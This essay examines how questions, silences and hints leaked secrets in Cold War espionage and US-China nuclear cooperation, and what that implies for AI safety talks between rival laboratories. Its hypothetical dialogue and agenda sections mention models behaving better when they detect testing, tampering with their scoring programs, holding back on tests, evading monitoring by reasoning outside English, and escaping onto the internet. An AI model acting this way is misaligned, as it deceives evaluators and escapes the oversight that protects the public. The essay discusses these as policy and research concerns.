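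The last two answers in the table were wrong. The Nagasaki bomb did work by compressing plutonium, and Los Alamos had abandoned a simpler plutonium design in 1944 because some of the atoms split on their own too often. Bohr had spent time at Los Alamos and probably knew both facts, so he may have been evasive, or the transcript may be inaccurate. The Soviets could check what he said about compression because Klaus Fuchs had already sent them a description of the plutonium bomb. They may have asked the question to test him.

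That question was risky, however, because the Smyth Report had not mentioned compression. If Bohr passed the list on to anyone at Los Alamos, that person could have wondered how the Soviets knew to ask. They might have thought of it themselves, but a spy was the other obvious explanation.

Bohr also doubted that a more powerful "super-bomb" was possible. Atomic Archive's *Bohr's Opinion and the Technical Council of the Special Committee* reports that this did not reassure the Soviet project's leaders, though it encouraged them to concentrate on the atomic bomb first. Kurchatov still had several scientists study the idea, and they presented their findings that December. So the Soviets checked an expert's opinion when it would have been dangerous for him to be wrong.

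A dispute about Terletsky's interview with Bohr began in 1994, when Pavel Sudoplatov, a retired Soviet spymaster, published his memoirs. In his story, as summarized in Time's *Did Oppenheimer Really Help Moscow*, Terletsky told Bohr that a Soviet reactor wouldn't work, and Bohr explained what had gone wrong. The Federation of American Scientists called this account provably false. But according to The Moscow Times' *Ex KGB West Was Used to Build Bomb*, the director of the Russian state archives said the transcript confirmed Sudoplatov's claims about Western physicists.

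The transcript doesn't support the story about the reactor. None of the 22 questions mentions a failed reactor, and the Soviet Union didn't start its first one until December 1946. *Soviet nuclear espionage in the USA during world War II* makes a milder claim, that the interview supplied information the Soviets still needed to build the bomb. That is also hard to accept, because Bohr gave few figures, got two important points wrong, and otherwise mostly repeated what anyone could buy in a bookshop. Kurchatov's praise shows that the answers were useful as confirmation.

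### What the Germans wanted to know

During the Second World War the British controlled most of the German spies in Britain and read the questions that German intelligence sent them. One stated aim of the committee that supervised these double agents was to learn about German plans from the questions. Masterman (1972), who chaired the committee, describes how the British used them in *The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945*, which he wrote in 1945 as a secret report.

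Questions about food showed the clearest pattern. In the autumn of 1940 the Germans wanted to know where Britain kept its food stores, which would matter to an invading army. By the following spring they were asking more about rations, and then about prices and how much food was arriving from overseas. The British concluded that Germany had given up hope of a quick victory and was relying on its blockade. In August 1941 they told this to the army, which had already reached the same view from other evidence. Similarly, the Germans asked mainly about fighter airfields during the Battle of Britain, and about bomber airfields once British bombers were attacking the Continent.

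In the best-known case, nobody realised in time what the questions implied. Dusko Popov, a Yugoslav double agent whom the British called Tricycle, left for the United States in August 1941 to build a spy network for the Germans. He carried a questionnaire that they had photographed, shrunk and hidden under full stops. A third of its roughly three typed pages concerned Hawaii. Most of the other questions were general, such as how many bombers American factories produced each month, but on Hawaii the Germans asked for sketches of particular airfields, the locations of ammunition dumps and fuel depots, and details of a new dry dock at Pearl Harbor.

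The British had copies by August 19, and the FBI had the questionnaire too. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on December 7. Masterman thought one could fairly deduce from the questionnaire that Pearl Harbor would be the first target if the United States entered the war, and that plans for the attack were well advanced by August. He regretted that the British hadn't pressed the point on the Americans, whose job it was to interpret the questionnaire. Loftis, in *FBI Skullduggery*, claims that J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's head, sent President Roosevelt only a part about aircraft production and pilot training.

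Masterman's deduction probably owed a lot to hindsight. Pearl Harbor was the main base of the American Pacific Fleet, so any hostile navy would have wanted to know about its docks. Up to the autumn of 1942 the Germans also asked their agents in Britain about 354 factories and firms, and an analyst who treated each question as a sign of a planned attack would have raised many false alarms. The level of detail on Hawaii was still unusual and should have made an attack there seem more likely, but the questionnaire didn't mention Japan or a date, so it couldn't show who would attack or when.

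Late in 1943 the British feared that Germany had a devastating new weapon to use against London, so they had Garbo, the double agent the Germans trusted most, ask cautiously about it. They reasoned that the Germans wouldn't leave him in the city if they expected to destroy it. The answers were mostly reassuring, though the Germans warned him that an attack would come. The first flying bombs arrived in June 1944. A German officer who had known Garbo's real loyalty could have learned from his question what the British feared.

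### Silence and refusals

Silence can give something away too, if listeners know what they would normally hear. The usual example is Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist who in 1940 had helped discover that uranium atoms sometimes split on their own. As the story is usually told, he was serving in the air force early in 1942 when he visited a library in Voronezh to see how foreign physicists had responded to his discovery. He found no papers on fission by the leading American physicists. He concluded that their work had become secret and that they must therefore be trying to build a bomb, and he wrote to tell Stalin.

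Flerov was right. Physicists in the United States had been withholding papers on fission since 1940, including Fermi's measurements on graphite. If Aschenbrenner is correct, that secrecy deprived the German project of its best chance of a reactor. It also gave Flerov his clue, but he could infer from it only that an American project existed. The Germans could have learned from the graphite paper which material to use.

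His reasoning had a weakness, because the war had also taken many physicists away from their usual research to work on radar and weapons. The effect of his letter is also unclear. Soviet spies had reported on British bomb research in autumn 1941, so the Soviet government had a better source when it decided to restart its own work in September 1942.

How much a refusal reveals depends on how often the speaker would refuse even with nothing to hide. Suppose Pavel thinks there is a 30 percent chance that Ruth's laboratory owes its success to the source of its practice jobs. He expects her to decline to discuss them nine times in ten if it does, and three times in ten, out of caution, if it doesn't. If she declines, his estimate should rise to 56 percent (0.27 / (0.27 + 0.21)). If she answers freely, it should fall to about 6 percent.

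If her employer forbids all talk about data and Pavel knows it, her refusal doesn't change his estimate of 30 percent. So a laboratory that wants to protect one topic has to make its staff decline many harmless questions around it. This is tedious and makes the staff less useful to talk to.

In 1977, Richard Sigel, of a German laser fusion group, asked Ray Kidder whether the group should pursue the approach the Americans had classified. Sigel learned almost nothing from Kidder's refusal to comment, since he already knew the approach was secret. Encouragement or a warning to avoid it could have shifted the work of a whole laboratory.

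Kidder did give some advice. The letter that Morland published reports that Sigel's superior, Witkowski, thought the group should neither stress nor avoid the subject. Kidder agreed, and said they should study how laser light affects light, medium and heavy elements "without prejudice." The advice sounds neutral, but a listener who expected Kidder to steer him away from a secret could have taken encouragement from it.

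Sigel gave away much more than Kidder did. By asking, he revealed that the Germans understood the approach and its advantages, knew it was classified, and had not yet decided whether to pursue it. Kidder took this back to Livermore, where the classification officer told Washington that Japanese and Canadian researchers probably knew the idea too. He inferred this from their growing emphasis on how x-rays carry energy, much as Pavel had drawn inferences from Ruth's emphasis. He expected the Germans to keep their speculations to themselves for a while but publish once they had results, and he suggested that waiting silently for this might not be the best policy.

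### Questions in talks about AI safety

Suppose Ruth and Pavel meet again a year later, this time in official talks about AI safety. Both want to know how the other's models fail and how to test for those failures, but their employers have told them not to reveal how their models are built. Pavel has brought three questions.

| Pavel's question | What it reveals about his laboratory | What Ruth's answer could reveal |
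|---|---|---|
| Does your newest model behave better when it can tell that you are testing it? | It has seen or suspects this in its own model, so its test results may be too good | Whether her laboratory can detect the difference |
| How do you stop a model from tampering with the scoring program during a three-day job? | It gives its models three-day jobs, and they can reach the program that scores them | Whether she also uses such jobs, and how she scores them |
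| Did your monitoring still work after the model stopped reasoning in English? | It has a model that reasons in some other form, or plans to build one | Whether her laboratory has tried the same thing |

The first question reveals a problem that many laboratories could have, so it gives a competitor little help. The second reveals how long a job Pavel's models can attempt. He could leave out "three-day" and still get a useful answer, unless the trouble only appears on long jobs. Ruth would then be answering a different question.

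The third question is the most dangerous because the important information is in its assumptions. If Ruth's laboratory has never considered letting a model reason in anything but ordinary language, she learns that a competitor thought it worth trying. If her laboratory has tried it, she could reveal that just as easily by replying that the monitoring stopped working within a week. If she looks puzzled instead, Pavel learns that her laboratory probably isn't pursuing the idea.

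Pavel could ask how to monitor a model whose reasoning people can't read. Researchers discuss that problem openly, so the question wouldn't show that he has such a model. But Ruth would probably give him an answer he could have found in a published paper. If both laboratories instead answered the same list of questions, written by an outsider, the questions would reveal nothing about his work. But the list might miss the failure that worries him most.

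Official talks also differ from the dinner because Pavel's colleagues can help him prepare, as Kurchatov's did for Terletsky, and can study the answers afterward. A vague answer may mean nothing to Pavel, but a colleague who has been stuck on that problem for months might understand it immediately. Ruth's colleagues can study his questions in the same way.

### Misread emphasis and planted questions

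Listeners often misinterpret these signs. OpenAI twice mentioned a learned scoring function when it announced o1, and outsiders built elaborate systems around their guess about what that meant. A researcher may also talk at length about a subject because she finds it interesting, or ask about it because her manager told her to.

Over dinner, Chinese hosts once asked the wife of Hopkins, a scientist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, about a paper she had written twenty years earlier. Hopkins, who had forgotten that she wrote it, told an interviewer from the laboratory that the hosts were showing how much they knew about their visitors. Someone who took the question at face value could have concluded that China had a new interest in the paper's subject.

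Even occasional wrong answers can often mislead when each question depends on the last. If Ruth's nods are wrong one time in ten, because she lies, misunderstands or doesn't know, Pavel will end up with the wrong idea about a third of the time. Each nod gives him about half a bit of information, so he would need roughly twice as many to be reasonably sure.

A speaker can also mislead deliberately without saying much that is false. When German flying bombs began to hit London in 1944, many fell two or three miles short of the center. The Germans needed reports from their agents to correct the aim. The British had those agents exaggerate the number of bombs that fell in the north and west, and say as little as possible about the south and east, so that the Germans would think they were overshooting and shorten the range. For the rockets that followed, the agents reported real explosions in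 central London but gave the times of rockets that had landed five to eight miles short. In four weeks early in 1945, the average point of impact moved east by about two miles a week, until it was well outside London. Masterman had no direct proof that the reports caused this, but a captured German map based on them placed the average point of impact in the middle of the city.

People can also ask questions to mislead a rival. Pavel could ask Ruth several detailed questions about tree search, which his laboratory gave up long ago, in the hope that hers will spend a few months on it. At the end of his report, Masterman worried that the Germans might have deceived the British as thoroughly as the British had deceived them. He didn't accept the comforting explanation that his own side had been cleverer.

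A planted question also takes up time Pavel could have used to ask about a problem he really has. And it may not fool someone as experienced as Ruth. She will expect a person who has worked on tree search for months to know where it usually goes wrong, so if he asks beginner's questions, she may guess that he isn't working on it.

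## Whether a safety dialogue can share methods without sharing capability

Sometimes a government wants its rival to act on a hint. In the early 1960s the United States began fitting some of its nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that stop anyone without the code from setting the weapon off. Americans had good reason to want Soviet weapons locked too, since a rogue Soviet officer could have started a war that neither government wanted. In 1962 and 1963 they passed the idea to the Soviet Union in a speech and in conversation, without handing over a lock.

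In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding compares this with three later cases. The United States withheld complex versions of the locks from China and Pakistan. But between 1994 and 2007 it shared with Russia complex methods for keeping warheads safe and secure, after years of joint work between the two countries' weapons scientists.

Ding's explanation depends on how complicated the technology is. An engineer who hears that the Americans lock their bombs with a code can design a simple lock without knowing anything about American bombs. A more advanced lock has to sit deep inside the weapon so that a thief can't bypass it. To help another country install one, experts have to discuss how its warheads work, and probably how their own do. Some of what they know is tacit, so they have to meet many times, and at any meeting somebody could let a secret slip. Ding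 argues that governments take this risk only when their scientists already know and trust each other.

But the contact that builds this trust also passes on skill. The Glasgow physicists Collins studied came to trust their Russian colleague by working beside him, and they learned to measure sapphire the same way. An American who has worked with a Russian for ten years probably knows which questions to deflect, but the Russian has had just as long to learn how the American works.

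The cases also differ in ways unrelated to trust. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, counts 1,054 American nuclear tests, 715 Soviet tests and only 45 Chinese tests, so Russia had much less to learn from American scientists than China did. The breakup of the Soviet Union had also left Russia's weapons complex in turmoil, which made help urgent. American officials feared that better control over its weapons would encourage Pakistan to keep them closer to launch, according to RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025). The United States might have helped Russia and refused Pakistan even if it had trusted both equally.

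The country receiving help has reasons to be careful too. It may have to show foreigners where its weapons are weak. Pakistani officials reportedly also suspected that American locks could hide a switch for disabling their weapons.

### Los Alamos and the Chinese weapons laboratories

Hecker directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997 and spent years trying to set up a program with China like the one with Russia. His account shows how much each side could learn from contacts that were supposed to be about science or safety.

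In 1982 Harold Agnew, a former head of Los Alamos, became the first Westerner to visit China's nuclear test site. His hosts asked many questions about American weapons, and he said he told them very little. They also asked for help with coded locks. Agnew took the request to Washington, where officials refused it, saying the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty didn't allow such help. He also took home some pieces of rock, because Los Alamos wanted to know how the ground at the site carried the shock of an explosion. In 1990 five more Americans visited the site, three of whom had ties to American intelligence.

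By 1994 Hecker and his colleagues had learned enough from talking with Chinese weapons scientists to tell the Department of Energy that China's warheads apparently weren't "one-point safe," meaning that an accident that set off the explosive at a single point could cause a nuclear explosion. The warheads also seemed to lack explosives that resist going off by accident. The Chinese scientists wanted help with safety, and in discussing it they had revealed a serious weakness in their arsenal. A rival could use that information in a crisis, so Pakistan's reluctance was not unreasonable.

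The same scientists could keep a secret when they wanted to. In October 1994 Hecker brought four colleagues to China's main weapons laboratory, in Mianyang. He found his hosts candid, even about the Tiananmen Square protests. But that week the laboratory carried out a nuclear test more than a thousand miles away, and he didn't learn of it until later.

The Chinese scientists hoped to collaborate on basic physics and the safety of warheads, but the American government allowed only work on nonproliferation and on guarding and accounting for nuclear material. The laboratories had to coordinate all their contacts through officials from six agencies, who supervised the program. In its first two years the program held five major workshops, and in June 1998 it demonstrated equipment for protecting nuclear material at a civilian institute in Beijing. But Los Alamos lost its close ties with the Chinese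 weapons scientists and couldn't follow up the research they had discussed.

### The Cox Report and the replies to it

In 1999 a U.S. House committee led by Christopher Cox charged that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American nuclear weapons. Some of the evidence came from a Chinese informant who had walked into a CIA office in Taiwan in 1995. His documents contained detailed information about the W-88, a warhead for submarine missiles, and some about six other warheads. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) reports that the committee also alleged that China was using the laboratory program to gather intelligence.

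A group of scholars at Stanford replied that the committee had got some important facts wrong and drawn conclusions that its evidence didn't support. They complained that a reader couldn't tell how much China had learned by spying and how much from public sources.

A government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah took the charge of espionage more seriously. According to Hecker's summary, the panel found that China had obtained classified information by spying, including at least basic design information on several modern warheads. The panel thought this had probably sped up parts of the Chinese program by letting it "focus down critical paths," that is, by narrowing the search, as Ruth's hint narrowed Pavel's. It thought China had more likely used the information to improve its own designs than to copy American ones. It recommended that the government assess its scientific contacts with China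 instead of simply ending them.

None of this shows that a warhead secret passed through the laboratory program. Peter Lee, a visiting scientist, did give secrets away in conversations in Beijing hotel rooms, but that was in 1985, a decade before the program's first meetings. Hecker writes that nobody has proved the accusations of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos. As the laboratory's former director, he has an interest in saying so, though he also calls the security violations of Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist, egregious.

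China broke off contact with the American weapons laboratories after the Cox Report. In late 2003 Qian Shaojun, the general in charge of its nuclear weapons research, said he would resume it if the Department of Energy stated in writing that the earlier cooperation had been legal and had benefited both sides. Officials in the Bush administration were willing to call it legal, but not beneficial. A Chinese colleague told Hecker why the general insisted on both points. Many people in China had believed the Cox Report and concluded that their own weapons pioneers owed their success to theft, and even some of the pioneers' friends and relatives seemed to think so. A scientist who accepts help from a rival also risks his reputation at home, since people may later give the rival credit for everything he has done.

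Hecker also infers from this history that China cared less about particular weapons than about how American laboratories trained people and did research, which makes it harder to choose a safe topic. Information about a weapon goes out of date, he argues, but a country that learns how to run a good laboratory can use that knowledge indefinitely. Scientists who returned to China from American institutions brought back habits such as checking computer programs carefully against experiments. China's weapons laboratory later opened its own graduate school, partly to preserve tacit knowledge, and the school had 1,266 students by the end of 2021.

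If he is right, even a workshop on how to count containers of uranium could have taught Chinese scientists something valuable about managing research. But the added leakage was probably small, because China had other ways to learn the same things. Thousands of its students attended American universities, and the Americans publicly described their approach to maintaining weapons without tests. Russian weapons scientists also began working with Chinese ones in the early 1990s, on subjects closer to weapons than anything the American program allowed.

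### The AI topics that reveal the most

American and Chinese researchers collaborate on AI more than researchers from any other two countries. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, ask which kinds of safety research governments could add to this collaboration without helping a rival too much. They consider four risks. Joint work could make AI more capable everywhere, or help the rival more than it helps the country in the lead. It could also expose other national secrets, such as weaknesses in a power grid, or give a partner a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a back door in shared software.

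They apply these to four areas of research.

| Area | Example | How a rival could benefit | Their judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking how much computing power a training run used | Inspectors could learn about the other side's chips and security, and a partner could build in a way to cheat | Less difficult |
| Protocols | Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident | Very little, if the parties only write down what they all know | Less difficult |
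| Infrastructure | Sharing software or computers for safety research | The same tools could help build stronger models | More difficult |
| Evaluations | Testing whether a model can help with a cyberattack | Tests show developers what to aim for, and some methods of testing also improve a model | More difficult |

Each area contains both safer and riskier subjects. Sharing a test for biased answers gives away much less than sharing a test for hacking ability. In verification, Bucknall and colleagues point to the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution, so everyone knew in advance how much the other side could see. An AI agreement could work similarly if a device in a data center reported to the other side only whether a training run had gone over an agreed limit, without revealing how the laboratory had used its chips.

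Bucknall and colleagues rank only the risks of each area and leave the benefits to later research, so a topic's place in the ranking doesn't show whether it is worth discussing. Protocols are low in risk largely because they record what everybody already knows, which also means they may do little to make anyone's model safer.

### Why the same method makes a model safer and stronger

Training on human feedback shows why safety research so often helps capability. The laboratory uses people's choices between pairs of answers to train a second model, which predicts those choices by giving every answer a score. If answers A and B score *a* and *b*, the predicted chance that a person will prefer A is

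1 / (1 + *e*^−(*a* − *b*))

If two answers score 2 and 1, for example, the chance that a person prefers the first is about 73 percent. The laboratory adjusts the scoring model until its predictions match people's choices, then trains the original model to write answers that score well.

The formula works the same way whatever people's reasons for preferring an answer. The model becomes less dangerous if they choose answers that refuse to explain how to poison someone, and a better programmer if they choose programs that run without errors. OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. RAND adds that a government could use the method just as well to teach a model Communist Party ideology.

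The basic method is public now, so Ruth wouldn't give much away by explaining it. But her laboratory may have better ways to collect people's choices, or to keep the model from exploiting flaws in the scores. If she explained these to make Pavel's model safer, she would also make it more useful.

A capability test can also be used to train a model. To find out whether a model can break into computers, a laboratory builds a simulated network, gives the model a goal, and writes a program that checks whether the model has reached it. Reinforcement learning needs the same parts, so a laboratory that receives two hundred such tasks can train its own model by running it on them thousands of times and rewarding each success. If Ruth reports only her model's score, Pavel learns that a model can do this but gets no tasks to train his own on.

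Testers also look for ways to get the best performance out of a model, which they call elicitation, because a test that misses a dangerous ability is useless. "Think step by step" is an old example that anyone could apply to ordinary work, and Bucknall and colleagues note that some reasoning models now have it in their standing instructions. Research into how a model works inside is mainly meant to check that a system is safe, but RAND reports that in a few cases it has also led to more efficient designs, which would especially help a country short of chips.

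### How deep the talks should go

Because of these overlaps, RAND advised the American government in January 2025 that discussing risk-management procedures and incident reporting with China might be safer than discussing technical matters. The United States could also learn from such talks, since all three of China's regulations on AI systems already required some kind of incident reporting, while Americans were still debating how to do it.

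The argument for going further is that procedures alone don't make a model safe. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, May 2026) proposed that the two governments begin by discussing how to test models for extreme risks. They could discuss, for example, how to organize red teams, the people who try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the problem before release. A model built in either country can cause harm in the other, so each country benefits if the other tests its models well.

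Singer, who works at the Carnegie Endowment, an American research organization, also set limits. He thought neither side should share the specialized knowledge it gives models in fields such as biology, or explain how it prompts models to disclose sensitive data. He also thought the American government should work closely with the companies that build the models, so that its negotiators don't reveal trade secrets by accident.

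This line would be hard to keep to in conversation. Suppose Pavel asks how long Ruth's red team needs, and she says six weeks, because its engineers spend the first four retraining the model to stop it from holding back. Pavel asked about organization, but he has also learned that a test without this retraining would miss some of what his own model can do. The retraining is the kind of elicitation method that Bucknall and colleagues worry about.

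How much this matters depends on what Pavel's laboratory already knows. Singer mentions that Shanghai AI Lab had developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that Jack Clark, a founder of Anthropic, called the results similar to his company's. If Chinese researchers can already run such tests well, an American who discusses them gives away less. RAND grants that China's researchers will probably discover most of the same secrets eventually, but argues that even a few months' lead could be important if progress at the leading laboratories speeds up. Such a lead could matter, but faster progress would also bring the harm from a badly tested model sooner.

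RAND raises another objection, which applies even if nothing leaks. An army that trusts its AI more may use it in places where a failure could start a war, just as people drive faster in a car with good brakes. Procedures could have this effect too, so the objection is a reason to be careful about any safety cooperation and doesn't favor one topic over another.

### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

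The first official talks between the American and Chinese governments on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, accomplished little. Singer writes that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its limits on chip exports. There was little danger of a technical leak, since the Chinese delegates hadn't come to talk about technology. In November of that year, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, which they could do without discussing how any model works.

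After President Trump met Xi in September 2026, the United States announced two further steps on September 25, a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue," as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China's statement a day later called the dialogue a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue," according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*. The next exchange was due by November.

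The incident channel is close to what RAND recommended. The dialogue could be very safe if the participants discuss principles, or quite revealing if they discuss how each side tests its models. The two sides share some interest in testing. Scott Bessent, the American Treasury secretary, warned earlier in the year that attackers could use AI for large-scale attacks on American banks, and banks in Shanghai have similar weaknesses.

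### An agenda of five topics

Suppose Ruth's and Pavel's laboratories are in rival countries, hers is ahead, and the two attend official talks with the agenda below. The ratings are rough judgments based on the evidence so far, and they would change if the gap between the laboratories changed.

| Topic | Hint it could carry | Who could use the hint | Safety value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning each other about incidents | Low, unless the warning describes what the model was doing | A laboratory with a similar model | High if the harm can cross a border |
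| When to halt training or delay a release | Low | Hardly anyone | Medium, if both sides keep their word |
| Checking how much computing power a training run used | Low for a yes-or-no check, medium if inspectors see the hardware | Chip designers and hackers | High if there is a limit to enforce, otherwise low |
| Organizing tests for dangerous abilities | Medium, or high if the test tasks change hands | A laboratory with a strong model and spare chips | High |
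| Stopping models from tricking their scoring programs | High | A laboratory some months behind | High |

A good warning about an incident can leave out most of what a competitor would want. If a model at Ruth's laboratory escapes from a test onto the internet, Pavel's government needs to know how it got out, which systems it reached and how to recognize it. It doesn't need to know that the model had been working alone for eleven days when it escaped. Pavel's laboratory could learn from that detail how long a job a competitor's model can handle, and so what to aim for.

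A negotiator can reveal something about her side's models by which limits she resists, even in talks about when to halt training, which seem to involve no technology. If Ruth's side accepts every proposed limit except the one on hacking, Pavel may suspect that her newest model is close to it. He could be wrong, since her side may only think that limit is badly written. Even if he is right, he has learned about her model's hacking ability but not how to build such a model.

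A check on computing power needs the least talk once it is working, but engineers from both sides have to design it first, and they will want to know which chips the other side uses and how someone might tamper with them. This is why Bucknall and colleagues list the exposure of hardware as a danger, even though they rate verification as one of the less difficult areas. They suggest developing the system in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws, which would also make it harder for either side to hide a way to cheat.

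Each laboratory could keep its tasks for testing dangerous abilities private. The two could agree on what to measure, how many attempts to allow and what to report, and then each could test its own models. Ruth would have to take some of Pavel's results on trust. She could ask an outside body to look at a sample of his tasks, but then its staff would see them too.

The last topic is the hardest, because the safety method and the capability are almost the same thing. A model that tricks its scoring program may also learn to deceive people, so both governments should want to prevent such tricks. But a laboratory that can prevent them can train its models on longer jobs. If Ruth's answer narrows Pavel's list of ideas, it could save him about three months, or less if he would soon have heard it elsewhere. Whether that is too much depends on how dangerous his models would be in the meantime.

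She could give him part of the benefit by describing how to recognize a model that cheats, without explaining how her team stops it. Pavel could then keep such a model off the market. He could also use her description to penalize cheating during training, so withholding her team's method reduces the hint but doesn't remove it.

### Safeguards and what they cost in candor

Nobody has compared similar talks with and without any of the usual safeguards, so the evidence for them comes from cases that also differed in other ways. The best example of choosing topics in advance is a series of workshops that Stanford held with Chinese nuclear experts between 2014 and 2020. Brandt and Hecker write that the organizers worried about touching on national secrets and giving away intellectual property, so they had participants work out what terrorists might do with radioactive material and what a system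 to stop them would need to achieve. The organizers left the equipment to each country, reasoning that China could by then build whatever it thought essential.

The workshops continued for six years, until the pandemic, so people can evidently do useful work within narrow limits, but nobody measured whether anything leaked. A participant may also keep a serious problem off the agreed list because naming it would reveal something.

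Reviewing in advance what people may say has greater drawbacks. The six agencies that supervised the laboratory program in the 1990s limited it to safeguards for nuclear material, and there is no public evidence that a warhead secret got out through it. But the scientists with the most to say to each other stopped meeting. The review also failed to protect the program from suspicion, since the Cox Report ended it anyway. In 2004 Los Alamos tried a lighter method, listing the benefits, the risks and ways to reduce the risks for each subject it wanted to discuss with China. In talks about AI, the companies would have to help with the review, as Singer suggests, because an official may not recognize a trade secret. But the companies could also use the review to hide their failures by calling an embarrassing test result confidential.

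The choice of participants has the best evidence behind it, because Collins's laser builders learned only from people who had built a laser themselves. Diplomats are therefore unlikely to explain how to stop a training run from collapsing, but they may not understand what the other side tells them about a dangerous failure. A possible compromise is to send engineers who test models but don't train them. They would know more about how models fail than about how to build a better one, though at a small laboratory the same people may do both.

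Participants' official status matters as well as their expertise. When Hecker was planning his 1994 visit, the Chinese physicist Yang Fujia told him that he could deal directly with the weapons laboratory if he came as a scientist, but would have to go through the military authorities in Beijing if he came as an official. Yang advised "no mixing." Scientists who don't speak for their governments can admit a problem without committing anyone to a position, but their agreements don't commit anyone either. In a review that Hecker cites, Brad Roberts of Livermore found that unofficial nuclear talks with China helped each side understand the other's terms and fears but produced no lasting change in policy.

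Exchanging written answers removes tone of voice, hesitation and quick follow-up questions. It also gives a colleague time to catch a sentence that reveals too much. The laser builders' trouble with written instructions suggests that writing would keep a good deal of skill from rivals. But AI researchers have done much better with written hints, as DeepSeek and Moonshot did after OpenAI announced o1. A rival can also pass a document around an entire laboratory, where somebody may notice what the person at the table would have missed. And people write less frankly than they speak, particularly about their own mistakes, which participants in a safety dialogue most need to hear about.

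Debriefing a scientist can help her side work out what it learned and what it gave away, though it can't take back what she said. Livermore learned from Kidder's report of his conversation in Germany that foreign scientists had discovered an American secret, and Hecker sent Washington a detailed report after his trip to Mianyang. For talks about AI, the laboratory could have someone who knows the rival's published work go through Ruth's notes with her the next day, while she still remembers what Pavel asked.

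If Pavel knows about the debriefing, he will assume that anything he tells Ruth in confidence will reach her employer, and he may not mention the failure he is most ashamed of. Debriefing also depends on the honesty and attention of the person who was there. Peter Lee told nobody about his answers in Beijing for twelve years. Ruth would presumably tell her colleagues everything she remembered, but her notes would not include a nod she gave at the wrong moment without noticing.
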